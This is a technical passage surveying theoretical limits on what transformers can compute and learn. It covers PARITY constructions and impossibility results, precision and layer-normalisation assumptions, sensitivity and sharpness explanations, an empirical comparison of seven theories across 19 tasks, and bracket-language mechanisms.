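The first five questions concern the kind of network the theorem covers. The other four concern what exactly the theorem claims about it.

1. What kind of attention does the theorem assume, and is there a mask? A limit on unique hard attention doesn't apply to a language model, because soft attention can average over many positions. Masks matter for constructions: the three-layer PARITY transformer in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) works only if every position can read all the others, as Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) point out in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*. A model that generates text can't use it.

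2. How many bits does each number have? Constant precision keeps soft attention within AC0, while logarithmic precision allows more. A real model has constant precision, but the limit takes effect only on long inputs. If a computer adds up ones in the half-precision (16-bit) format, the total sticks at 2,048, and with 32-bit totals it sticks at about 16.8 million. On shorter inputs, the weaker limit for logarithmic precision is the safer one to rely on. Rounding can also add abilities. Svete and colleagues note that the result of rounded additions depends on their order, which lets otherwise linear parts of a network compute nonlinear functions.

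3. Can width, depth or precision grow with the input? In a trained model they can't, so a construction that needs growth describes a series of ever larger models. Sometimes the required growth is trivial. Svete and colleagues need enough bits at each position to tell the positions apart, which takes 20 bits for a million tokens, and a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536. Sometimes growth doesn't help at all. For a single layer of attention alone, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that dimension and precision add nothing beyond a limit set by the number of heads, the vocabulary, the output labels and the length of the string.

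4. How does the model know where a token is? A masked transformer without position vectors can't compute PARITY even on very short strings, whatever its size, according to *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020). If every token is a 1, each position averages identical vectors, so the output is the same after one token as after two. A special start token removes this obstacle, and Yang and colleagues use one in a two-layer PARITY construction that has a mask and no other position information.

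5. Does the theorem include layer normalisation? This step divides a vector by its standard deviation, so it can enlarge small differences. Theorists often leave it out. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), for example, omits it because it needs extra care at fixed precision.

6. How accurate must the output be? The depth bound by Krishnan and Mossel disappears if we round the output to any number of digits. For yes-or-no answers, a model may only have to give the right answer a probability above one half, or it may have to clear that threshold by a fixed margin.

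7. Does the model have to be right on every input? With a worst-case bound, such as the one for induction heads, a model that is too small could still be right on nearly all ordinary text.

8. Does one network have to handle all lengths? Yang and colleagues let position vectors and precision depend on the input's length, and weights on a maximum length, but ask for a statement of how hard these are to compute, for the same reason that theorists require circuit families to be uniform. If a theorem excludes only a single network for all lengths, a suitable network may still exist for every length up to a real model's context window.

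9. Does the proof rely on a conjecture? The limits on tracking five cups and on chains of $k$ lookups do. A conditional bound is a good reason to doubt an explanation, but it can't refute one.

### Seven verdicts on PARITY

The table shows how much these answers affect whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute PARITY at every length. The main construction comes from *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022), and the strictest limit comes from *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026). In the table, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that implementations add to the variance in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero.

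| Attention | Numbers and normalisation | Required output | PARITY? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any precision | Right side of ½ | No (Hao and colleagues) |
| Soft | Constant precision | Right side of ½ | No (Li and colleagues) |
| Soft, two layers | Exact, no normalisation | Right side of ½ | Yes (Chiang and Cholak) |
| Soft, three layers | Exact, normalisation with $\varepsilon=0$ | Fixed margin | Yes (Chiang and Cholak) |
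| Soft | Exact, normalisation with $\varepsilon>0$, bounded weights and position vectors | Fixed margin | No, nor any other non-constant function (Kövér and colleagues) |
| Soft, four layers | Exact, no normalisation, growing position vectors | Fixed margin | Yes (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) |
| Soft, one layer | Exact, no normalisation | Right side of ½ | No (Kozachinskiy and colleagues) |

These results are compatible because each positive result uses something that the negative ones exclude. Chiang and Cholak's construction is an example. Its input has $n$ tokens, with a special token at position 0 followed by bits, $k$ of which are ones.

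In the first layer, a head averages the bits, so every position receives $k/n$. The position vector at position $i$ contains $i/n$. Three ReLU neurons compare the two numbers using the same bump as in the proof of universal approximation, and output $1/n$ if $i=k$ and 0 otherwise. This marks the position whose number equals the number of ones. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones, and the network subtracts what the second reads from what the first reads. If $n$ is even, the difference is

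$$s=(-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2},$$

where the constant $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. A positive $s$ means that $k$ is odd. For the string 101 and $c=1$, we have $n=4$ and $k=2$, so $s\approx-0.095$ and the answer is "even".

Unique hard attention can't compute the average $k/n$, and constant precision can't store it accurately enough. In half precision, for example, numbers just below 1 are $1/2{,}048$ apart, so on longer inputs some neighbouring values of $k$ give the same stored average. The first two rows are therefore consistent with the third.

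The third row also depends on counting any output on the correct side of one half as correct. At $n=1{,}000$, $s$ is about $\pm1.5\times10^{-6}$, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, and it classified strings of up to 1,000 bits with perfect accuracy but almost no confidence.

Layer normalisation with $\varepsilon=0$ solves this problem. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that sets every entry of the vector to zero except $s$ and $-s$. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives these two entries a fixed size, however small $s$ was. But every implementation they know of uses a positive $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, one normalisation enlarges a number by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt\varepsilon\approx316$. An $s$ of $1.5\times10^{-6}$ therefore becomes at most 0.0005, and the result still shrinks towards zero as the string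 gets longer.

### Why a fixed margin excludes every function

Kövér and colleagues derive a general limit from this shrinking in their Corollary 3.4. They require the output to be at least $\xi$ for "yes" and at most $-\xi$ for "no", for some fixed $\xi>0$.

If the weights and position vectors are bounded, so are the attention scores, and no single position can receive more than a constant times $1/N$ of the attention on a string of length $N$. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, each normalisation can enlarge the effect of one token only by a bounded factor. Flipping one input bit therefore changes the final output by at most $C/N$, where $C$ does not depend on the string or its length. But if a function is not constant at length $N$, there is some string on which flipping one bit changes the correct answer, so the output has to move by at least $2\xi$. Hence

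$$2\xi\le\frac CN,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad N\le\frac{C}{2\xi}.$$

On longer strings, the transformer can't compute any non-constant function with this margin. It can't even report whether the first bit is a 1.

The proof gives little idea of when this happens in practice. The constant $C$ includes a factor of $(1+1/\sqrt\varepsilon)^{2L}$ for a network with $L$ layers. With $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, this factor is about $10^{10}$ for two layers and $10^{60}$ for twelve. It is an upper bound on how much normalisation could amplify a change, so a real network may well fail at much shorter lengths, but the theorem doesn't guarantee failure at any length we could test. Kövér and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may exceed practical input lengths, and the transformers they trained learned the first-bit function reliably at moderate lengths.

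The limit also depends on the bounds on weights and position vectors. Chiang and Cholak show that multiplying all attention scores by $\log n$ is enough to compute the first-bit function with a fixed margin. The score for the first position then grows with the input length, so that position always keeps more than half of the attention.

The four-layer PARITY construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues uses position vectors whose entries grow polynomially with position. These vectors let one head put nearly all its attention on the position whose number equals the number of ones, where it reads $+1$ if that number is even and $-1$ if it is odd. The construction works with or without a mask, and the position vectors don't depend on the total length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues say that polynomial growth makes the construction possible to implement on inputs of practical size. This seems optimistic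 for low-precision models, because one entry of the vector at position $i$ is $i^{10}$. At position 1,000 that entry is $10^{30}$, and the largest half-precision number is 65,504.

### One layer is wrong on about half of all long strings

The last row of the table is an impossibility result that holds even with exact numbers, any fixed width and any position vectors. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped individually, averaged over random inputs. PARITY on $n$ bits has average sensitivity $n$, because every flip changes the answer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer is at most $\sqrt n$ times a power of $\log n$.

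To prove this, they write each head's output at the last position as a fraction. Once we fix the last token, the numerator and denominator are sums over positions, and each term depends on only one bit. The layer's output then depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree, and a theorem by Kane bounds how often such signs change when we flip a bit.

The theorem is about exact computation, but it also implies that a one-layer transformer fails on typical inputs. Suppose a function disagrees with PARITY on a fraction $\delta$ of all strings of length $n$. When we flip a random bit of a random string, the function's value changes unless exactly one of the two strings is an error, which happens with probability at most $2\delta$. Its average sensitivity is therefore at least $(1-2\delta)n$. For a one-layer transformer, the average sensitivity divided by $n$ goes to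 zero, so $\delta$ must approach $\tfrac12$, which means the transformer does hardly better than guessing on long random strings.

### The induction-head bound for a layer with 12 heads

Suppose someone wants to use the bound for induction heads to argue that a single layer of a small language model can't do the lookup. The layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, and it uses 16-bit numbers and a context of 1,024 tokens.

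The proof by Sanford and colleagues, in which Alice sends Bob a summary of her tokens, gives

$$hmp\ge\frac{n-1}{2C}$$

for any one-layer transformer that solves the task. In this case, $hmp=12\times64\times16=12{,}288$ bits. At $n=1{,}023$, the longest odd length that fits (the proof's strings have odd length), Alice holds only 511 bits. If $C=1$, the layer has about 24 times the capacity that the bound requires, so the bound excludes nothing.

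The bound begins to exclude the layer when $n$ exceeds $1+24{,}576\,C$. The theorem states only that $hmp=\Omega(n)$, without specifying $C$, but we can estimate $C$ from the appendix. Alice sends 65 numbers per head, each rounded to $3p=48$ binary places. Over 12 heads, this comes to $12\times65\times48=37{,}440$ bits, so $C\approx3$. The numbers can be as large as $2^{16}$, so including the digits before the binary point raises $C$ to about 4.

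We also have to choose a value for $m$. Sanford and colleagues define it as the embedding dimension, which would be 768 if the 12 heads divide the vector evenly. We can use 64 instead because the matrix that maps each head's output back to 768 dimensions is fixed, so Bob can apply it himself.

| $C$ | $m$ | The bound excludes the layer from about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 24,600 tokens |
| 3 | 64 | 73,700 tokens |
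| 4 | 64 | 98,300 tokens |
| 3 | 768 | 885,000 tokens |

The proof therefore starts to apply at an estimated 75,000 to 100,000 tokens, about 70 to 100 times the model's context, though a trained one-layer model would probably fail long before that. If Alice's message were shorter, the threshold would be lower. A reader can't tell from the $\Omega(n)$ statement alone whether the bound begins at 2,000 tokens or two million.

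Bounds with explicit constants are easier to check. The function-composition bound by Peng and colleagues shows that a layer can't reliably compose two functions if $h(m+1)p<n\log_2n$. For this layer, the left side is 12,480, so the bound applies once each function's table has at least 1,218 entries. The two tables then take at least 2,436 tokens, which again is too many for the context.

*Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) gives a bound that does apply at 1,024 tokens. If a layer with $h$ heads computes the parity of $n$ bits, and the step after attention is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most $r$, then $hr\ge n/4$. With 12 heads and 1,024 bits, $r$ must be at least 22, whatever the dimension and precision. But the bound doesn't directly cover a standard layer, which follows attention with a ReLU network rather than a ratio of polynomials.

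### What asymptotic bounds are good for

A bound that excludes nothing at 1,024 tokens can still help us understand what kind of mechanism can do a task. At a fixed length, a large enough lookup table can compute any function, so we learn little about an architecture when some network succeeds there. Kolaitis and Sengupta defend unbounded length as a useful abstraction that lets us treat a transformer like a machine with a fixed number of states. If the same weights must work at every length, a lookup table is no longer an option, and the network needs a mechanism of fixed size.

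For PARITY on 20 bits, a lookup table has about a million entries. A feedforward network that counts the ones needs only 20 hidden neurons, but it needs one more for each extra bit. Chiang and Cholak's transformer without normalisation has two layers and nine dimensions at any input length, and only its position vectors change. All three solutions work on 20 bits, but the asymptotic result captures a real difference between them.

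If an asymptotic result shows that no mechanism of fixed size can do a task at every length, a model that does it perfectly on 1,000 tokens must be relying on some limited resource, which researchers can look for. It may have memorised common cases, or it may use more layers for longer inputs, as a transformer does when it composes moves in pairs. In either case, its accuracy should fall when inputs become too long, and the lengths at which it falls may help show which resource ran out.

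This defence works better for some bounds than for others. The fixed-margin limit excludes both the first-bit function and PARITY, so it can't explain why transformers learn the first-bit function but fail on PARITY. Its constants are also so large that a model may never exhaust the resource. The one-layer bound for PARITY is more informative. It allows MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity of order $\sqrt n$ is just low enough, and a single head can compute MAJORITY.

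## Which of the representable functions training finds

Chiang and Cholak showed that soft-attention transformers can represent PARITY by writing down weights that compute it. Ordinary training rarely finds these or any other working weights, although recurrent networks learn PARITY easily. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, list several studies in which transformers struggled to learn PARITY and solutions for short strings failed on longer ones.

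Training can fail even on very short strings. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on strings of eight random bits. There are only 256 such strings, so each appeared about 256 times in the largest training set, which had 65,536 examples. Training went through the set eight times. The test examples were drawn separately at random from the same 256 strings, so a network could have got everything right by memorising the answer for each string. Five networks trained this way reached between 49.7% and 59.1% accuracy on the training examples themselves, where guessing gives 50%.

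These networks are easily large enough to represent the table, so a limit on representational power can't explain the failure. One attention head can average the eight bits, which leaves only nine possible averages, and a feedforward layer with 1,024 neurons can turn each average into the right answer. Each run lasted only 2,048 steps, so longer training might have succeeded, but that many steps was enough for many other tasks.

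### Average sensitivity

The best-developed explanation uses average sensitivity, which also gave the bound for one-layer transformers on PARITY. If the sensitivity of a function $f$ at a string $x$ is the number of bits whose flipping changes $f(x)$, then the average over all strings of length $n$ is

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}^n}\bigl|\{i: f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\}\bigr|,$$

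where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with its $i$th bit flipped.

The average sensitivity of PARITY on $n$ bits is $n$. If a function depends on only $k$ fixed bits, flipping any other bit doesn't change the output, so its average sensitivity is at most $k$.

MAJORITY lies in between. Take an odd length $n=2m+1$. A single flip changes the result only if the vote is as close as possible, with $m+1$ bits on one side and $m$ on the other. In these strings, flipping any of the $m+1$ bits on the winning side changes the answer. There are $2\binom{n}{m+1}$ of them, so

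$$\mathrm{as}_n(\text{MAJORITY})=\frac{2(m+1)}{2^n}\binom{n}{m+1}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

The table gives values for strings of 101 bits. FIRST is the function that returns the first bit.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Share of strings with sensitivity 0 |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 0 |
| AND of two fixed bits | 1 | 25% |
| Parity of three fixed bits | 3 | 0 |
| MAJORITY | About 8 | About 84% |
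| PARITY | 101 | 0 |

The two columns rank the functions differently. FIRST looks easy by average sensitivity, but as with PARITY, every string has at least one bit whose flip changes the output.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

When attention spreads over a long string of $n$ bits, flipping one bit changes an average by only about $1/n$. To compute PARITY, the network has to turn this change into a different answer, whichever bit is flipped. Layer normalisation can help by enlarging the change by a factor of about $1/\sigma$ for a vector with standard deviation $\sigma$.

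Hahn and Rofin measure this enlargement by taking the largest value of $1+1/\sigma$ over all positions in each layer and multiplying these values together. (If the implementation adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to the variance, $\sigma$ includes it.) They call the product the blowup, $B(x)$. For a network with $H$ heads per layer, they prove that

$$C\cdot\mathbb E\bigl[B(x)^2\bigr]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac Hn,$$

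where $C$ depends on the architecture and the size of the weights. For PARITY, the right side grows like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, so longer strings require larger weights or a larger blowup. For MAJORITY and for functions of $k$ bits, it doesn't grow. MAJORITY still needs a large blowup on strings with a nearly tied vote, but these make up a shrinking share of all strings.

A large blowup makes a solution fragile. A vector has a tiny standard deviation only if its entries are almost equal, and a small change to the weights makes them differ more. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, for example, one entry is about $+0.0000015$ for odd strings of length 1,000 and $-0.0000015$ for even ones, and normalisation then enlarges it. Adding 0.001 to that entry's bias makes the entry positive for every string, so the network always answers "odd".

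To state this in general, Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the output when all the weights together move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction:

$$S_{\rho,n}=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\bigl(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $T_\theta(x)$ is the output with weights $\theta$. If the outputs are $+1$ and $-1$ and the width $d$ is more than 12 times the number of layers $L$, then

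$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ S_{\rho,n}\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

The last term is negligible in a wide network, so the bound for PARITY is almost 1, which is the squared change from replacing every output with 0. A random change to the weights, however small, therefore ruins a PARITY network on long enough strings. For MAJORITY and functions of $k$ bits, $\mathrm{as}_n(f)/n$ goes to zero, so the theorem doesn't require a sharp minimum.

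Weights that compute PARITY on long strings are therefore isolated, since nearly all of their neighbours compute something else. Hahn and Rofin argue that this is why training has trouble finding them, and why solutions for short strings don't extend to longer ones. When they trained transformers on strings of increasing length, sharpness rose for PARITY and hardly changed for MAJORITY.

The requirement disappears if the model writes down intermediate results, such as the parity so far.

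The theorem proves that the minima are sharp, but not that training can't reach them. It also applies only in the limit of infinite string length, so it guarantees nothing about strings of eight bits. Sharpness may contribute to the failure on those strings, but nobody has proved that it does.

### How much of the weight space a function occupies

Kövér and colleagues approach the question through volume. If we choose a transformer's weights at random, what kind of function does it compute? Suppose the transformer has $L$ layers of width $D$. They prove that, with probability 1, the number of strings of length $N$ with sensitivity 0 is at least

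$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

for all sufficiently large $N$. If a function has fewer such strings at arbitrarily large lengths, the weights that compute it at every length have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume at all. PARITY has no strings of sensitivity 0. Neither does FIRST, nor the parity of any fixed set of bits. MAJORITY has exponentially many, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its weights have positive volume.

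The proof again depends on normalisation. Flipping one bit changes the final output by at most a constant times

$$\frac{B(x)\,B(x^{\oplus i})}{N}.$$

If both blowups stay below about $N^{\zeta/2}$ for some $\zeta<1$, this goes to zero. Then no flip can change a confident answer, so $x$ has sensitivity 0.

A larger blowup requires some position in some layer to have a standard deviation below $N^{-\zeta/(2L)}$. A random bias vector produces this only if $D-1$ independent quantities are all close to zero, which has probability of order $N^{-\zeta(D-1)/(2L)}$. Allowing for every position, and for $x$ and its $N$ neighbours, multiplies the probability by about $N^2$. In a wide network, the sum of these probabilities over many strings and all lengths is still finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many lengths are exceptions.

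The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Layer normalisation has $\varepsilon=0$. (With a positive $\varepsilon$ and bounded weights, no non-constant function survives on long strings anyway.)
- The weights are uniformly random in a bounded set, or come from a sufficiently narrow Gaussian distribution. Token and position vectors are fixed in advance.
- The output must clear a fixed margin on every string.
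- The strings are long enough, with no estimate of how long that is.

For a network with four layers of width 256, the theorem guarantees $N^{26.9}$ strings. This exceeds $2^N$, the total number of strings of length $N$, until $N$ reaches 207. The theorem as stated therefore can't apply to shorter strings in such a network, and it may start to apply only at much greater lengths.

Kövér and colleagues call PARITY and FIRST "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, which goes further than the theorem. Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, and it can approach a set of measure zero. When it minimises $x^2$, it converges to $x=0$, a point that a random starting value would almost never hit. They acknowledge that training differs from random sampling, but cite evidence that networks generalise better to functions that occupy more of the weight space.

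The volume is also zero only because the function has to be right at arbitrarily large lengths. Suppose some weights compute a function on all strings of length 100 and exceed the required margin on each one. There are finitely many such strings, and the output changes continuously with the weights unless a normalisation divides by zero, so all sufficiently close weights work too. The solutions at any one length therefore have positive volume.

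Measurements on strings of 100 bits, using a small positive $\varepsilon$, are consistent with this. The researchers computed sensitivities for 500 random transformers under each of four ways of choosing the starting weights. In all four cases, the vast majority of strings had sensitivity 0 or close to it. This isn't just because insensitive functions are more common, because a function chosen at random from all Boolean functions has, on average, one string with sensitivity 0, and about 37% have none.

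They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings per task. All the networks trained on FIRST and MAJORITY learned them perfectly, with sensitivities of 1 for FIRST and either 0 or about 50 for MAJORITY. Networks trained on PARITY had higher sensitivity on some strings, but did not learn the correct profile, in which every string has sensitivity 100. The results were similar for parities of 5 to 50 fixed bits. At this length, average sensitivity is a better guide to FIRST than the number of strings with sensitivity 0.

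### Seven theories and 19 tasks

Altabaa and colleagues tested how well seven theories predict what transformers learn. They turned each theory into a rule that classifies tasks as easy or hard. Four of the rules are based on whether a task is a star-free language, is in AC0, is in TC0, or has a C-RASP program. Under the sensitivity rule, a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$. This rule applies only to functions of random bits, so it covers only nine of the 19 tasks.

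The other two rules measure communication. In MPC, the Massively Parallel Computation model behind the bound on chains of lookups, a task is easy if a fixed number of rounds is enough. BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) cuts the string in two at an arbitrary point. A task is easy if the answer can be computed from the second part, a fixed number of bits that summarise the first part, and a fixed number of tokens selected from the first part using the second. PARITY is easy by this rule because one bit can record the parity of the first part. MAJORITY is hard because the count of ones needs more bits as the string grows.

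"Easy" means different things for different theories. A C-RASP program for a task proves that a transformer can do it, while membership in TC0 means only that the TC0 bound doesn't rule it out.

The researchers compared the predictions with three experiments, counting a task as solved when accuracy reached 90%, on a scale where guessing usually scores 0:

1. *Learning at one size.* They trained a transformer with four layers and a width of 256 on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested it at that size. They tried five sizes of training set with five random seeds each. A task is easy if at least one of these 25 runs solves it at size 256.
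2. *Length generalisation.* They trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They combined three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position, giving 27 configurations, with five seeds each. A task is easy if some single trained model solves it at every size.
3. *Pretrained models.* They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of the task and three solved examples, with reasoning turned off. A task is easy if at least one model solves it at size 128.

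These are some of the results:

| Task | Theories that predict "hard" | One size | Longer inputs | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND or OR of all bits | None | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| MAJORITY | Star-free, AC0, BAPO | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| PARITY | Star-free, AC0, C-RASP, Sensitivity | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Symbol at a given position | Star-free, C-RASP | Easy | Not graded | Hard |
| Parity of two hidden bits | None | Easy | Easy | Not tested |
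| One induction hop | C-RASP | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Two or three hops | C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| One bracket type, depth up to 4 | None | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| One bracket type, any depth | Star-free, AC0, BAPO | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Whether an edge is in a list | Star-free, C-RASP | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Whether two nodes are connected | All six that apply | Hard | Hard | Hard |

### Counting correct predictions

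The next table shows how often each theory was right. The first two columns give the results for learning at one size, split by type of prediction. The last row is a baseline that predicts every task is hard.

| Theory | "Hard" predictions correct | "Easy" predictions correct | One size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 9 of 11 | 6 of 8 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
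| AC0 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 2 of 2 | 8 of 17 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 5 of 6 | 7 of 13 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 1 of 1 | 5 of 8 | 6 (of 9) | 5 (of 6) | 2 (of 7) |
| "Always hard" | 11 of 19 | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

Across all seven theories, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions for learning at one size were correct (85%), compared with only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones (57%). We would expect this if the "easy" predictions mostly concern what a network could represent, since training may fail to find a function that the network can represent.

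In the first experiment, TC0 and MPC do slightly worse than the baseline of calling every task hard, and for pretrained models no theory beats that baseline. C-RASP does best overall. It beats the star-free rule by three tasks on longer inputs, but by only one task in each of the other two experiments. Such small leads mean little because there are only 19 tasks, and several are variants of each other (one, two and three hops count as separate tasks).

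Some of the wrong predictions are easy to trace to a missing operation. The star-free, AC0 and BAPO rules all assume hard attention, which can't average over the whole string, so they wrongly predict that MAJORITY is hard. C-RASP can average but can't look up a token by its content, so it wrongly rules out a single induction hop. Networks learned that task from scratch and, in five of the 27 configurations, extended it to inputs of size 256.

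This is a serious omission for describing trained models in C-RASP, because induction heads are among the best-established mechanisms in language models. The omission can also make C-RASP programs very long. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for a certain family of lookup tasks with a size parameter $m$, one softmax head of width proportional to $m$ is enough, but a C-RASP program must have size at least on the order of $2^m/m$. For $m=20$, that is about 52,000, ignoring constants.

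### Correct predictions with the wrong reason

On at least four of the ten tasks that C-RASP correctly predicts to be hard, the networks don't fail for the reason the theory gives. C-RASP can't express PARITY for all lengths, but the networks already failed on eight bits, where they could have represented the answer. The theory predicts that two and three hops are hard because C-RASP has no lookup by content, but the same argument rules out one hop, which the networks learned. The fourth task is checking whether a graph contains a given edge.

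The input for that task is a list of edges followed by a question about one of them. Small transformers trained with labels on only the final answer failed to learn the task. When the question came first and every edge was labelled by whether it matched the question, at least one run at each size solved the task, except at size 128, where the best run reached 87%. One configuration's solution also generalized from small graphs to graphs with 256 nodes.

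They conclude that the original failure was one of learning. This seems right, since a small transformer can easily do the lookup. But they made two changes at once, adding extra labels and giving the network access to the question as it processed each edge, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

The set-up probably matters for the induction hops too. Altabaa and colleagues' networks solved two hops only at size 8 and never solved three. Even at size 8, they may have memorised the answers. The inputs use four symbols, and no symbol appears twice in a row, so there are only $4\times3^7=8{,}748$ possible inputs of size 8, and the largest training set would contain nearly all of them. At size 16 there are more than 57 million.

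Sanford and colleagues, by contrast, had trained four-layer models that could do four hops. Their models were trained to give an answer at every position, on a mixture of hop counts. In the new experiment, only the last position had a label, and each network was trained on one hop count. Networks of this depth can therefore learn to chain lookups, and "hard" in the table applies to a particular way of training them.

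The bracket tasks show how much a task's apparent difficulty depends on which configurations and seeds are tried. With one bracket type and unlimited depth, the fixed architecture in the first experiment succeeded only up to 64 pairs, so the task counts as hard. It counts as easy in the length-generalisation experiment, where a network from one seed in one of the 27 configurations trained on strings of at most 32 pairs and solved the task up to 256. That network had a start token and no position vectors, which suits the C-RASP program that counts brackets, but the researchers don't report whether it works by counting.

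With depth limited to 4, the results were reversed. The fixed architecture learned the task at every size, but none of the 27 configurations extended it to 256 pairs.

Position encodings generally had a large effect, and no single scheme worked for every task. For example, relative encodings worked for the single hop, and sinusoidal encodings worked for fetching a symbol from one of the first 20 positions. None of the seven theories accounts for this.

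### The parity of two hidden bits

In one of the tasks, the network has to output the parity of two bits, whose fixed positions it must discover from examples. The two accounts based on sensitivity differ on this task. The function's average sensitivity is 2 at every length, so Hahn and Rofin's argument gives no reason to expect difficulty. But no string has sensitivity 0, so by Kövér and colleagues' theorem the set of weights that compute the function at all lengths has measure zero.

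Altabaa and colleagues classify the task as easy, but only barely. At each size from 64 up, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded.

The successes don't contradict the theorem, because each of these networks had to be right at only one length, where solutions can have positive volume. The many failures have a simpler explanation than the theorem. Each hidden bit on its own is statistically independent of the answer, so early in training the gradient gives little indication of which bits matter. The number of possible pairs of positions also grows from 28 at size 8 to 32,640 at size 256.

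The AND of two hidden bits was much easier to learn. Both explanations can account for this, since each of its bits is correlated with the answer and a quarter of all strings have sensitivity 0. FIRST is a better test. Its one relevant bit determines the answer, but it has no strings of sensitivity 0, so the theorem groups it with PARITY. Transformers learned it perfectly at length 100, which favours the explanation based on correlation.

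The length-generalisation experiment points the same way. There, the hidden bits were at positions 6 and 11, and the networks trained only on sizes up to 32. At least one of them then computed the parity of the two bits correctly up to size 256. Training can thus reach weights that work at 256, at least when short strings make the relevant positions easier to find. (The comparison isn't exact, as this experiment also tried more architectures.)

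### Pretrained models

The five pretrained models solved only two of the 17 tasks at size 128, the AND or OR of all bits and the edge lookup. Both can be solved by checking whether a single item is present. None of the models reached the threshold at that size on MAJORITY or on naming the symbol at a given position, although the small transformers learned both tasks at size 256. Conversely, the small transformers failed to learn the edge lookup from final answers alone.

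When a pretrained model gets MAJORITY wrong on 128 bits, the architecture's limits are an unlikely cause, because four layers are enough to learn the task at twice that length. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that the causes may include how the model splits text into tokens, what its training data contained, and how it learned many tasks at once, none of which architectural theories include.

The researchers also ran GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning, which allows more than a single pass, and it solved most of the task settings up to size 128. The exceptions were binary addition, the AND of three bits at given positions, and the bracket tasks. In the addition tasks, between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of tokens, depending on the format, but excluding them wouldn't have changed the verdict. The bracket tasks required a list of every token that could legally follow each prefix, which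 makes 257 lists for 128 pairs of brackets. Altabaa and colleagues think this format, rather than the brackets, probably caused the failure.

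## Different mechanisms for the same function

We can know which function a network has learned without knowing its mechanism. For a few simple tasks, researchers have worked out how varied the possible mechanisms are. Their results also cast doubt on some standard tests for telling mechanisms apart.

### Attention patterns for balanced brackets

Bracket languages are useful for studying both what networks learn and how they do it. In a string with several types of bracket, each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. A programmer would use a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. A transformer can imitate this with two layers. The first computes each bracket's nesting depth, and the second attends to the last unmatched opening bracket and retrieves its type. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported this stack-like attention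 pattern in trained models in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported it with a mathematical construction in 2021.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked what other solutions there are. They considered two-layer transformers with a *minimal first layer*, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. In the second layer, a position with score $s$ and value $v$ contributes $e^{s}v$ to a sum, and layer normalisation rescales the total. If the model predicts optimally at every length, the contributions of a matched pair must cancel:

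$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}v_{\text{open}}+e^{s_{\text{close}}}v_{\text{close}}=0,$$

once we subtract the mean from each vector. The proof inserts more and more copies of one matched pair into a string. These pairs don't change which closing bracket is allowed next. But if each pair added something to the sum, enough of them would drown out everything else after rescaling, and the model would lose track of the unmatched bracket.

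The scores depend on which position is attending, but the values don't. The two contributions can therefore cancel for every closing bracket that attends to them only if the difference $s_{\text{open}}-s_{\text{close}}$ is the same for all those brackets. This is the *balance condition*. Wen and colleagues prove that it is necessary if no value vector becomes zero when we subtract its mean. It is also sufficient for suitable first-layer vectors when a six-layer ReLU network follows the attention.

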